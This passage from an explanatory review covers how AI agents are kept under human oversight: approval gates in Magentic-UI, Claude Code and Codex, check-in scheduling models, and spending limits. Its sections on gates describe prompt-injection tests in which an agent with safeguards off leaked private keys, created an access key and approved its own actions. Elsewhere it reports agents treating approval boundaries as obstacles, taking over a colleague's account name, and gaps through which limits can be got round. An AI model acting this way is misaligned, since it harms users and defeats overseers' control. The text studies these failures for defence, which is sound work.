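*Think Before You Act* (2026) avoids part of this problem by leaving the scoring to existing benchmarks, which inspect the final state of a database or a set of simulated tools. Before the agent runs, Claude Opus 4.6 turns a company's policy into yes-or-no questions, a rule for combining the answers, and code that checks facts in the records, such as whether a customer booked within the last 24 hours. When the agent tries to change a record, the code runs and a separate model, Kev-27B, answers the questions. If this check finds a violation, the harness returns the request to the agent with an explanation. The trigger is external, but the response is rather lenient, since no human reviews the request and, after two returns, the harness lets the agent's next attempt through unchecked.

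The largest gains came on 114 telecom support tasks. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for each of eight agents, by 17 percentage points on average. Opus 4.6 went from 39.5% to 80.7%, and the stronger Opus 5.5 from 74.6% to 82.5%. The main failure on these tasks is giving up too early, so a second check makes the agent stop less often by listing the steps the agent hasn't tried when it is about to hand the customer to a human.

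The telecom checklist can also prompt the agent to ask about something nobody has mentioned. Each condition stays open until someone has discussed it, so the agent can't rule out a roaming problem without asking whether the customer is travelling. However, the telecom gain disappeared when a different model played the customer.

On 50 airline tasks, the same measure improved for four of six agents and fell for two. Further tests on these tasks measured the effect of each part of the check. With GPT-4.1 as the agent and one run per task, success rose from 50% to 72% with the full check, to 68% with the code alone and to 57% with Kev's questions alone. Returning every request once without checking anything left success at 50%. But for another agent, gpt-oss-120b, returning requests at random helped as much as the real check, so that agent may have benefited just from getting a second try.

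The questions themselves had low recall. On 260 airline requests that the researchers had labelled, Kev flagged 32 of the 101 wrong ones and 2 of the 159 correct ones. Forty-two of the wrong requests violated nothing the questions checked, which was the company's policy but not what the customer had asked for.

### Why detecting a failing run may not help

An accurate failure predictor can make an agent less successful if the response to its warnings disrupts good work. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict from an agent's steps whether the run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94, far above that of the agents' self-assessments in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. When the model predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. With MiniMax-M2.1 as the agent, success on a question-answering benchmark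 fell from 64% to 38.5% or less.

Let p be the agent's usual failure rate, r the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

p · r − (1 − p) · d

In a simulated household, an agent running Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time without intervention (p). The intervention turned about 12% of those failures into successes (r) but about 56% of the successes into failures (d), so it raised the success rate by roughly 4.5 percentage points. If the agent had failed only half the time, with the same r and d, the intervention would have lowered the success rate by 22 points. It helps only when p exceeds d/(r + d), which is 82% here.

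In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) took 1,864 runs by two open-weight models, inserted a correction after every step except the last, using each of four methods, and let the agent continue to the end, which produced about 82,000 alternative endings. On one benchmark, in which agents write code to operate simulated apps, signs of uncertainty in the model's output distinguished failing from successful runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But the signals that did this best weren't the ones that best located the steps where a correction would help. A model used to find the first mistake usually placed it in the last third of the run, whereas corrections helped most in the middle. Correcting a successful run at a random step lowered its average score by up to 0.14 for one model and 0.32 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

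Li and colleagues then trained a monitor on the measured effects of corrections and limited how many successful runs it could disrupt. The monitor improved results in all 12 settings tested, by an average of 7.8 points. Uncertainty can therefore be useful, but how to respond to it has to be learned from experience.

These experiments insert advice into the agent's work, which disrupts it more than approval does. An approved action runs as the agent proposed it, so a confirmation gate ruins good runs mainly through mistaken refusals and delays. The timing problem also applies to human review, because the reviewer may have little left to decide if an alarm based on doubt goes off after the agent has made its crucial choice.

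A high AUROC can also merely reflect differences in difficulty between tasks. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends comparing runs of the same task and judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) also compares runs of the same task. If an alarm recognises only hard types of task, a designer could replace it with a list of those types, which would be an external trigger.

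### Hazards that the tests leave out

Most of these experiments measure whether the agent completed its task, not whether it did harm. A benchmark that checked only whether the unused buckets were gone would record a success even if the storage agent had destroyed the only copies of the invoices.

An agent that reports low confidence on difficult tasks can still miss a hazard it has not considered. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines ideal confidence at each step as the probability that the run will eventually succeed, given what the agent has seen so far. If 1 in 50 volumes is shared, as before, and nothing the agent has seen indicates which, an agent that reports 98% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. A confidence threshold would catch the shared volumes only if it held every deletion for approval.

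To test for hazards that an agent hasn't considered, an experiment has to include a danger that nothing in the task points to, and few experiments do. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) comes close because its tasks contain missing, ambiguous or contradictory information, and some of these problems appear only after work has started. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. The benchmark includes a task only if models that can't ask a human solve it at most 5% of the time. But a missing definition obstructs the task, which gives the agent a reason to ask. An agent deleting volumes has no such reason to ask when one of them is shared, because the deletion succeeds.

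A closer test would give agents many volumes to clean up. Another team would be using a few of them, and the evidence of this would be in a log that the task doesn't mention. Before each deletion, the experimenter could ask a separate copy of the agent what might go wrong. The answers would help to distinguish agents that considered whether a volume was shared and dismissed the possibility from agents that never thought of it. A run with a confirmation gate would show how many errors of each kind the gate brought to a reviewer.

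## How deployed agents decide which actions need confirmation

Singapore's IMDA suggests human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. A harness has to judge whether an action is either one from the surrounding facts and the request itself, which may be a click at some point on a screen or a command to run. Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have each built a different way to decide which requests need approval.

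### Labels on types of action

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its developers label each type of action "always", "maybe" or "never" irreversible. Uploading a file is "always", clicking a button is "maybe" and scrolling is "never". The harness asks the user for approval before every "always" action and runs every "never" action without asking. For a "maybe" action, it first uses a language model, the judge, to determine whether the user's approval is needed.

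The middle label is needed because a click can either open a menu or buy a plane ticket. The judge reads the proposed action and the task history, then answers yes or no to whether it needs approval. Microsoft instructs it to involve the user if the action could be hard to undo, affect other people, or harm safety, privacy or data, and to err towards asking when unsure. The instructions are inconsistent about creating files, which they list as an example of an action that needs no approval, while listing code that creates unapproved files as one that does.

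The labels limit what even a good judge can achieve. Let α be the share of harmful actions that carry the label "always", μ the share that carry "maybe", and j the fraction of harmful "maybe" actions that the judge flags. The share of harmful actions that the user gets to see is

α + μ · j

With α = 0.3, μ = 0.6 and j = 0.9, the user sees 84% of consequential actions. A perfect judge (j = 1) would raise this only to 90%, because the other 10% are labeled "never". On the web, where many consequential actions are clicks, most of the protection depends on j.

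Mozannar and colleagues tested the guard only together with the system's other safeguards, so their results don't give a value for j. They wrote 24 scenarios to trick the agent, using attacks such as fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions to leak the user's keys. None of the attacks worked. But in 14 of the 22 scenarios that the appendix describes, the agent drew up a new plan and waited for the user to approve it. It asked permission for the risky action itself in only three. In another, it printed the system's environment variables, where programs often keep secret keys, but the sandbox contained none to leak.

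When the researchers then turned the safeguards off, planted instructions got the agent to leak private keys and create a new access key for GitHub, a site that hosts code. They also got it to log in to its own web interface and approve its own actions. An approval gate is external only if the agent can't operate the channel used for approval.

### Claude Code's order of checks

Claude Code runs each tool call through a fixed series of checks, and the first check that applies decides the outcome. It checks the user's own rules first. Deny rules override ask rules, and ask rules override allow rules, however specific each rule is. For example, if a user denies every command that begins with "aws", Amazon's cloud tool, Claude Code also blocks a harmless "aws" command that lists files, even if the user has separately allowed that command.

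In auto mode, the harness next allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder. A second model reviews almost everything else. In Manual mode, the user must approve most edits, commands and network requests, but read-only commands still run without a prompt.

Anthropic lets edits in the project through because developers can review them afterwards with version control, software that records successive versions of files. The harness makes an exception for protected files, which hold the version history, Claude Code's settings, or scripts that other programs run automatically. An agent that could edit these freely might erase the record that makes its other edits reviewable, or loosen its own permissions, so an allow-rule in the settings doesn't exempt these files.

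An allow-rule also does not cover a deletion command that the harness recognises as targeting the whole disk, the user's home folder or the project folder. In auto mode, the user has two minutes to answer the approval prompt in the terminal. If nobody answers, the harness denies the command and the agent continues with other work. After three unanswered prompts, the harness immediately denies further commands of this kind.

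Developers of software built on Claude Code can add a function that approves or rejects tool calls, but Anthropic warns that calls approved at an earlier step never reach it. For example, if a company puts its rule about customer records in that function, but someone has already saved an allow-rule for the tool that deletes them, the deletion runs without the check.

### The edge of the sandbox

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, needs approval to edit files or use the network beyond the limits of its sandbox. By default, according to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, the operating system lets the agent's commands write only to the project folder and temporary folders, and gives them no network access. Codex reads files, edits them and runs commands within those limits without asking.

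The limits also cover any program that a command starts, such as a package installer. A write to a forbidden folder therefore fails even if it happens inside a script, where a rule that matches the text of a command might miss it. Claude Code also offers a sandbox for the same reason.

Under the usual settings, the agent itself submits the request to leave the sandbox, but the trigger is still externally imposed. The command fails without approval, so the agent has to ask even when it is certain it is right.

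A sandbox on the user's computer can't contain actions that happen on other computers. If Codex deletes a record from a connected customer database, for example, the deletion happens on the database company's servers. For such actions, Codex relies on labels, as Magentic-UI does, but the labels come from the tool's supplier. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets suppliers label a tool as read-only or destructive. Codex always requires approval for a tool labeled destructive, even if it is also labeled read-only.

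The standard cautiously assumes that a tool makes destructive changes unless its supplier declares otherwise (Vaughan, 2026, *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*). But a careless or dishonest supplier can declare a deletion tool harmless. Even an honest label can mislead, because "destructive" here means the opposite of "additive". An email tool only adds a message, so its supplier can truthfully label it non-destructive. Codex may still ask for approval before using it, because it can also ask about tools labeled as having side effects.

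### Listing dangers or marking out a safe area

An agent can be required to get human approval for any action on a list of dangerous actions, or for any action outside a set that the designer considers safe. The first approach lets an action that nobody has classified run without approval, while the second holds it.

Suppose an engineer lists delete_bucket and delete_volume as dangerous commands that need approval. A month later, the storage company adds a tool that sets an expiry date for files, and the agent uses it to make everything in test-exports expire the next day. The new tool isn't on the list, so the request goes through without approval and the invoices in test-exports are deleted. If the engineer had instead listed the commands that were safe to run without approval, such as those that only list and read files, the harness would have held the request even if she had never heard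 of expiry dates.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) recommends combining a deny list with an allow list. The harness blocks actions on the deny list, lets through those on the allow list, and sends the rest to a human, including any that nobody anticipated.

This also leads to more approval requests for harmless actions. *Auto-review* is an OpenAI feature in which a second model answers Codex's approval requests. In its guide to the feature, OpenAI advises users who get too many requests to adjust the boundary, for example by adding one scratch folder or allowing the exact command that runs a project's tests. It warns against allowing every command that starts with "python", because a Python program can do almost anything.

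Products mix the two approaches. Magentic-UI labels actions but can also restrict browsing to a list of permitted websites. It asks the user to approve any other site, giving the exact address, the page title and the reason for the visit. Claude Code in auto mode sends almost everything outside its safe area to a reviewing model, but that model relies largely on a list of things to block, so it may approve a dangerous action that isn't on the list.

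### What makes an action irreversible

Whether a command does harm can depend on the state of the folder it runs in. For example, "git reset --hard" returns a project's files to their last recorded version, which erases any changes the user hasn't recorded. Before a command that would discard such changes runs, the harness in Claude Code checks whether there are any and shows the result to the reviewing model, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's description.

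Anthropic's default rules also let the agent alter its latest recorded change if it made that change in the current session and hasn't yet sent it to a shared server. Once the change is on the server, where colleagues may have built on it, the reviewing model blocks any alteration except rewording the description. The agent may delete the exact computing jobs it started earlier in the session, but it may delete a database that somebody else created only if the user named that database. Codex makes a coarser distinction when a user opens a folder, recommending that the agent be allowed to edit freely if the folder is under version control and have read-only access if it isn't.

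In practice, an action is reversible if a good copy exists, nobody has yet acted on the result, and someone will notice in time to restore the copy. Labeling actions by type doesn't capture these conditions. For example, the tool call to delete a storage volume is identical whether the company backed it up that morning or never did, but the data can be restored only if there is a backup.

Impact is separate from reversibility, and Huang and Zhou classify actions by both. Turning a feature on or off for live customers takes seconds to reverse, but Anthropic's rules block it by default. An agent can't take back a search engine query, but Magentic-UI instructs its judge to allow one unless the query is sensitive.

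People also disagree about how much impact an action must have to justify asking for approval. Of 12 people who tried Magentic-UI in a study by Mozannar and colleagues, six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while two preferred more approvals than were strictly needed. Several wanted to approve payments. Four asked for a third option besides yes and no, to correct the agent when it stopped. IMDA's two examples don't settle these questions, so each organisation has to decide for itself.

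### Five actions in three designs

The table shows how each of the three products would handle five proposed actions. The third action, a force-push, replaces a branch's history on a shared server with the agent's version and can remove colleagues' work. For Magentic-UI, the table assumes that the developer labelled all five actions "maybe" and that the judge follows its instructions.

| Proposed action | Magentic-UI | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, usual settings |
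|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Runs, unless the file seems malicious | Runs; the first read outside the project prompts the user | Runs |
| Edit code | Usually runs | Runs inside the project, except for protected files | Runs inside the project, except for protected files |
| Force-push | Asks the user | Second model blocks it unless the user named the action and the branch | Needs approval to reach the network |
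| Email a customer | Asks the user | Second model checks what the user authorised | Depends on how the email tool describes itself |
| Delete a storage volume | Asks the user | Second model blocks it unless the user named the volume | Needs approval to reach the network, or because the tool declares itself destructive |

In Claude Code's auto mode, the last three actions may never reach a person, because the second model's refusals normally go back to the agent. A user who wants a human decision can write an ask rule, which prompts them even in auto mode. Codex's protection also depends on settings. If the user gives the agent's commands network access, a force-push no longer has to stop for lack of it.

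A check for the user's authorisation also doesn't show whether the user knew what they were authorising. If the head of the company names the idle volume and tells the agent to delete it, the second model may treat that as consent, but she may not know that the finance team uses it either.

### Confirmations trained into the model

A developer can also train the agent itself to ask before certain kinds of action. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which describes an agent that views web pages and controls a cursor, lists confirmation prompts before critical actions as one safeguard, alongside refusals of high-risk tasks and active monitoring. Training suits a browsing agent because the harness receives only a screen position for each click, and it takes an understanding of the page to tell whether that click will scroll the page or make a payment.

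When an agent is trained to ask for confirmation, the trigger is only partly external. As with a gate, the developer decides beforehand which actions require confirmation, and the agent should ask before buying something even if it is sure the user wants it. But the agent has to recognise during the task that a particular click is a purchase, so it may fail to ask about an action it misunderstands. If it mistakes the button that places an order for one that shows the delivery options, it won't ask, and no external check will catch the mistake.

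OpenAI notes that the main agent is trained to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The company gives this as a reason to have a separate agent decide whether an action may leave the sandbox.

Training has nevertheless made models much safer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or circumvent controls. It also resisted 99.79% of attacks that planted instructions in material from outsiders, up from 96.23%. Attackers can use such instructions to tell an agent to skip the confirmations it was trained to request.

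According to Tenten, a website for developers, Astra can also ask the user a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't answer, Astra may make a reasonable assumption about a routine detail, but it waits for an answer on consequential choices. This trigger is self-assessed, because Astra judges which choices are consequential.

### Which errors reach a gate

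A rule requiring approval for deletions applies however confident the agent is, so a reviewer gets to see hazards the agent never considered as well as those it dismissed. The rule also applies whatever the agent's motive. Anthropic notes that the defence is to block the action whether the agent has exceeded its instructions, obeyed a planted message or pursued an aim of its own.

A gate can only stop an error that involves a harmful step of a kind it covers, and some errors don't. One person in the Magentic-UI study saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust the answer anyway. A wrong figure in a reply doesn't trigger a gate, even if the reader then spends money because of it. An agent that forgets to make a backup doesn't trigger one either, because there is no tool call to hold.

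Other harmful actions fall inside the safe area. For example, Claude Code in auto mode and Codex both allow an edit that introduces an error into the code that calculates sales tax, without asking for confirmation. Version control can restore the old code, but any invoices sent in the meantime will still show the wrong tax.

An edit may also do no harm until another program uses the edited file. For example, an agent might change a script so that it sends a password to an outside server the next time it runs. This would look like an ordinary text edit to a gate that checked only the immediate effect of each tool call. Anthropic has the reviewing model look for such changes when the agent commits or pushes them.

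An agent can drift gradually from its original task, as when the storage agent moves from tidying folders to rewriting the backup scripts. This drift can also get past both a list of dangerous actions and a sandbox, because the agent may never exceed its permissions.

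## A model of how often to check in, and its test on users

A check-in can catch gradual drift because it happens regardless of what the agent is doing. More frequent check-ins take up more of the reviewer's time but leave errors less time to continue, so the best interval balances the two.

### The square-root rule

Suppose an agent makes errors at a rate of λ per hour, each error costs h per hour until someone finds it, and a check costs c. If checks come every T hours and find every error, an error goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average. The average cost per hour is

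c/T + λhT/2

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

T = √(2c/(λh))

Suppose a check takes $5 of someone's time, the agent makes one error every ten hours, and an error does $100 of damage per hour. The best interval is then one hour, which costs $10 per hour. Checking every 15 minutes or every four hours costs $21.25 per hour, nearly all of it for checks in the first case and for damage in the second.

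Rough estimates are good enough for this formula. If the agent makes four times as many errors as estimated, the best interval is 30 minutes and costs $20 per hour, but checking hourly costs only $25 per hour.

Engineers use the same formula for equipment that can fail without anyone noticing, such as a hospital's standby generator. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of Nakagawa's reliability textbook, also gives a more exact equation, which puts the best interval in this example at 59 minutes.

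*A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) derived the same kind of rule for how often to save the state of a long computation. A program that crashes loses the work done since the last save, which is half an interval on average. Young's example was an IBM computer that took 15 seconds to save and failed once every 14.7 hours on average, so the best interval between saves was 21 minutes.

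Young assumed that someone notices a failure at once, but an agent's error may stay hidden. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds that his formula is still a good approximation for hidden errors if the time between them is long compared with the time needed to save, detect and recover. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues find in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) that when detection is very slow, the best interval is at least as long as the detection delay. Hidden errors also make saved copies less useful, because restoring a copy that already contains the error brings the error back.

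### Confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo

In many tasks, an error mainly costs the user time, because they have to find the mistake and wait while the agent repeats the work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model of this cost. They first watched eight people supervise existing agents on tasks such as planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most people followed the same cycle:

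- **Confirmation:** they compared the result with what they wanted.
- **Diagnosis:** if it was wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake.
- **Correction:** they told the agent how to fix it.
- **Redo:** they waited while the agent repeated the work from that step.

In the model, an agent carries out N steps, each with its own probability of success, and one wrong step makes everything after it wrong. Let V(i) be the time the user can expect to spend from now on, once they have confirmed the first i steps. If the next check comes after step j, the expected time is

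T(i, j) = t_confirm + P(no error up to j) · V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) · [t_diagnose · (m − i) + t_correct + t_redo · (j − m + 1) + V(m − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j, and each t is the time for one confirmation, one step of diagnosis, one correction or one repeated step. V(i) is the smallest T(i, j) over all possible positions of the next check. Since V(N) is zero, the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards.

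Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, whose success rates are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Correction time drops out because the user has to correct every error wherever the checks are. When only step 5 remains, the user has to check after it, so

V(4) = 1 + 0.15 · (1 + 1 + V(4))

which gives 1.53. When steps 4 and 5 remain, checking after each takes 3.06 units on average, but checking only after step 5 takes 2.39, so the best schedule skips the check after step 4. Working back to the start gives the following totals.

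| When the user checks | Expected user time |
|---|---|
| After steps 2 and 5 | 7.5 |
| After every step | 9.0 |
| Only after step 5 | 9.7 |

The first check comes early because the first two steps are the least reliable. If the user finds that step 2 went wrong, the agent redoes it, and the next check comes after step 3.

The success rates can come from benchmarks, and the harness can update them as the user confirms or corrects steps. The calculation doesn't need the agent's own confidence, so the trigger can stay external. But a good schedule depends on accurate rates. In a simulated 16-step task, the model placed checks after nearly every step when each step succeeded 70% of the time or less, and only at the end when each succeeded 99% of the time.

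The model also counts only time, so deleting a database and renaming a folder affect the schedule in the same way if they take equally long and succeed equally often. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could count more than time and require a check for high-stakes actions regardless of the success rate, which would add a confirmation gate to the schedule.

### The study with 48 participants

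To test the model, Zhou and colleagues recruited 48 people from a university community to supervise a simulated agent. The agent filled a shopping cart in 8 steps, edited an image in 12 and played the cooking game Overcooked in 16. The researchers fixed its speed and based its scripted errors on failures they had seen in real agents. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the model's schedule and once with a single check at the end. The error came at the same point both times. Each participant also did one run without an error.

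With the model's schedule, the average time per task fell 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. It fell 17.4% for shopping, 15.6% for Overcooked and 7.5% for image editing. Participants spent more time on confirmation in total, but each confirmation was 38% quicker because they had fewer steps to consider. Most participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, while 15% preferred to check only at the end.

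Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

The savings would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because every run in the main comparison contained an error. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have no errors, and extra checks would only slow those runs down.

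The user study compared the model's schedule only with checking at the end, which the researchers chose because most existing agents work that way. It therefore shows that a few intermediate checks can save time, but not that the calculated schedule is better than a simpler one, such as a check every four steps. In simulations, Zhou and colleagues also compared the schedule with randomly placed checks. Random checks at the best frequency were only slightly slower, so if all steps are equally reliable, the number of checks seems to matter more than their positions.

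### When a check misses the error

So far, both models have assumed that a check finds any error. But the eight participants in the preliminary study failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. In three of these, they noticed the result was wrong but couldn't find the first mistake.

Suppose each check finds an existing error with probability r. The error then waits half an interval for the first check and a full interval for every further check it takes to find it. On average it takes 1/r checks, so the cost per hour becomes

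c/T + λhT(1/r − 1/2)

and the best interval is √(2cr/(λh(2 − r))). In the earlier example, a reviewer who finds half the errors at each check should check every 35 minutes, at a cost of $17.32 per hour. One who finds only a fifth of them should check every 20 minutes, at a cost of $30 per hour.

This assumes that a reviewer who misses an error may still notice it at the next check. Checking more often doesn't help with errors the reviewer can never recognise. For example, someone who doesn't know that the finance team keeps its invoices in test-exports may approve the agent's plan at every check. If half of all errors are like this and the reviewer always finds the others, checks can prevent only half as much damage, so the best interval rises to 85 minutes.

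Missing an error also makes later problems harder to diagnose. In the model, a user who has approved step 5 looks for later problems only from step 6 onwards, so if step 5 was wrong, they search the wrong part of the run. Approval can also go out of date. A volume may be idle when the user confirms the plan to delete it and in use an hour later.

### When redoing a step is not enough

The model assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step. This is true of filling a shopping cart, but not of sending an email or deleting files that have no backup. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, a check after an irreversible action can only document the result.

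Going back to an earlier state may not solve the problem, even when it is possible. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Restoring the agent's state from just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the agents would have repeated it. The cycle therefore needs the user's correction.

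On the other hand, agents repair some errors themselves, which the check-in model doesn't allow for. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied command-line agents running models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. A user who checks in may therefore spend time on a problem that the agent was about to fix.

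### Where in a run to place the checks

In half of the 1,184 failed runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7 and was past recovery by about step 12, but the first visible sign came around step 16. "Past recovery" here means that the agent never corrected the error, though a person might still have done so. A first check at step 15 would have come too late for the agent to recover by itself in more than half of these runs.

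This doesn't prove that agents make most of their errors early. If an agent were equally likely to go wrong at every step, the first error in a failed run would still tend to come early. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that the failure rate may be roughly constant throughout a task. Later analyses, including one by Ord, concluded that the rate falls as the task goes on.

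*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that these analyses can't establish whether the rate falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make a constant or even rising rate look like a falling one. Repeated runs of the same tasks gave no evidence of a falling rate. For five leading models in one dataset, they gave evidence against a falling rate, but only under assumptions that can't be tested with the data. If a designer knows how the rate changes, *Inspection Policies* recommends using the current rate in the square-root formula, so a rate four times as high halves the interval between check-ins.

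The best interval also varies from run to run. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Cadence*, had a model check a coding agent's work and advise the agent every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. On 155 tasks that the agent had failed alone, it succeeded 24% of the time with a check every 3 steps and 14% with a check every 15. On 145 tasks that it had solved alone, it succeeded at least 88% of the time at every interval, so frequent checks mainly added cost.

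The Cadence system therefore lengthens the interval after each check that finds no serious problem and returns to the shortest interval when it finds one. With this schedule, one agent solved 76 more of 300 tasks. The trigger is still external because the schedule depends on the checking model's verdict, not on the agent's confidence. But if the checking model overlooks an error, the next check comes later than it otherwise would.

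### Step and time limits as check-ins

Many products can stop an agent after a set number of steps. According to UiPath's *Notes de version des agents* (2025), developers using its automation software can set a maximum of between 1 and 100 rounds of reasoning, after which the agent must stop even if it hasn't finished. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, has a similar setting for the number of requests its agent can make. Such a limit works as a check-in if a person then reviews the work and decides whether the agent should continue; otherwise it only ends the run.

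A step can include more than one action. TanStack's *maxIterations*, a function for programmers who build agents, counts the model's turns, and according to its documentation, one turn can include many tool calls at once. An agent with a limit of ten turns could therefore delete hundreds of files before it stops.

Counting steps has an advantage over counting minutes if agents run at different speeds. If one agent works three times as fast as another, and so makes errors and does damage three times as fast, the square-root rule gives it an interval a third as long in minutes but the same number of steps. If the damage depends on time instead, as when a website shows customers a wrong price, minutes are a better measure of how much harm an error can do between checks.

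The agent also has to stop while it waits for the reviewer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that if the agent carries on, the reviewer may reject an action after other actions have already built on it.

### Errors without a suspicious action

A check-in can reveal an error even when no single action looks dangerous. Zhao and colleagues attributed 31% of decisive errors to a false assumption and 15% to a requirement the agent ignored or forgot. In one run, a command to enter a project's folder failed without an error message at step 2. The agent built an entire website in the wrong folder and discovered the mistake only at step 23, when it tried to record its changes. A reviewer could have seen the wrong location at step 10, but a rule triggered by dangerous commands would not have stopped the agent.

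Wang and colleagues found the same problem with an earlier monitor, which intervened when the agent's actions matched certain patterns. In 35 of 152 failed runs, it never intervened. In those runs, the agents had changed the wrong part of the code, written a faulty repair or fixed only part of the problem.

Check-ins can also catch an agent that has stopped making progress. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for an answer. A gate on account changes could have stopped the renaming, but nothing the agent did afterwards would normally trigger a gate.

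To notice drift or a misread goal, the reviewer needs to see what the user originally asked for. Zhao and colleagues used a separate model to flag partial runs that were already past recovery. Giving it the task's requirements as well as the task's name raised the share of failures it detected from 18% to 29%. For requirements that the agent had ignored, the share rose from 3% to 22%. A person might do better, but would need the same information.

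A check-in can't stop harm that begins and ends between two checks. If a harmful action takes d minutes and checks come every T minutes, the chance that a check falls during the action is d/T. For a deletion that takes ten seconds, that chance is about 0.3% with hourly checks. Checking every minute raises it to 17% but costs $300 per hour at $5 per check. A later check may still limit the damage if the storage company keeps deleted files for a few days and the reviewer notices the loss in time.

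## Limits on spending and permissions

A limit caps the harm an agent can do between check-ins. An agent that may spend at most $500 a day can't lose $5,000 in the ten minutes after a check-in, even if it is sure that its purchases are right.

### What each spending limit bounds

Suppose the head of the company lets the storage agent buy storage space and software. She can limit the size of each payment, the total over a period, the amount any one payee receives, or the number of payments.

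| Limit | What it bounds | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per payment | The cost of a single mistake | The agent splits a $5,000 purchase into fifty payments |
| $500 per day | The loss in one day | The agent buys the wrong thing for $450, or wastes $15,000 over 30 days |
| $200 per payee per month | What one seller can receive | Fifty sellers receive $10,000 between them |
| Ten payments per day | How often a loop can pay | One of the ten payments is enormous |

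A per-payment limit catches a misplaced decimal point even if the agent is certain of the amount. A limit on the total catches small purchases that add up, and a limit on the number of payments stops a runaway loop. An agent limited to $100 per payment, ten payments a day and $500 a day in total can still buy the wrong software for $90.

The way a spending limit resets can change how much an agent can spend in a short time. If a $500 daily limit resets at midnight, an agent can spend $500 at 11:59 p.m. and another $500 two minutes later. A rolling limit, which counts spending over the previous 24 hours, prevents this. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents' payments, uses rolling totals. In contrast, Dakota's documentation for its payment service, *Get a mandate's remaining budget (BETA)*, describes budgets that reset each month.

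When limits are set per payee, the total an agent can spend grows with the number of payees. Dakota therefore refuses to add a payee to an agent's list unless the agent also has an overall ceiling. In AESP, a payment goes through if any one of the agent's policies permits it, so a strict policy doesn't reduce what a looser one allows. If one policy allows $100 to a seller and an emergency policy allows $1,000 to the same seller, the agent can pay $1,000.

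An agent can also waste a lot of money within its budget before anyone can tell. Popov, in *Who Eats The Spending Gap When Agentic Spend Outpaces Proof Of Impact?*, gives the example of an advertising agent with a $200,000 budget that moves $1,000 an hour into a new mix of adverts. If the first useful sales figures take 48 hours, the agent has committed $48,000 by then. Popov proposes a second, smaller limit on spending on untested changes, such as $12,000, after which the agent must show evidence or get fresh approval. Switching to another channel or handing the work to a second agent must not reset the count.

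### A $300 gift that became $450,000

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave its entire holding of a cryptocurrency to a stranger on social media. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values the holding at $441,000 and identifies the agent's creator as Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee. Pash explains what went wrong in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*.

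The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the tokens and sent them to people who asked for money. After its session crashed, the new session had no memory of the 52 million tokens that the agent already owned. When someone asked for about $320, the agent bought roughly $300 worth, checked its balance and mistook the whole balance for the new purchase. No attacker was involved. A limit of $1,000 per transfer would have stopped the agent from sending the whole balance. A threshold on its confidence probably would not have, because it had just checked the balance and seen nothing wrong.

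The limit would have had to cover those tokens, though. According to *I-HITL* (2026), the company Circle lets users cap how much USDC, a digital currency, an agent may move, but a cap on one currency doesn't count transfers of another. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great* describes a shopper who found a similar gap. Her agent normally sent her a link to approve each credit-card purchase, but it bought a bikini without her approval because the shop took the money from her store credit.

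### Limits that ask and limits that refuse

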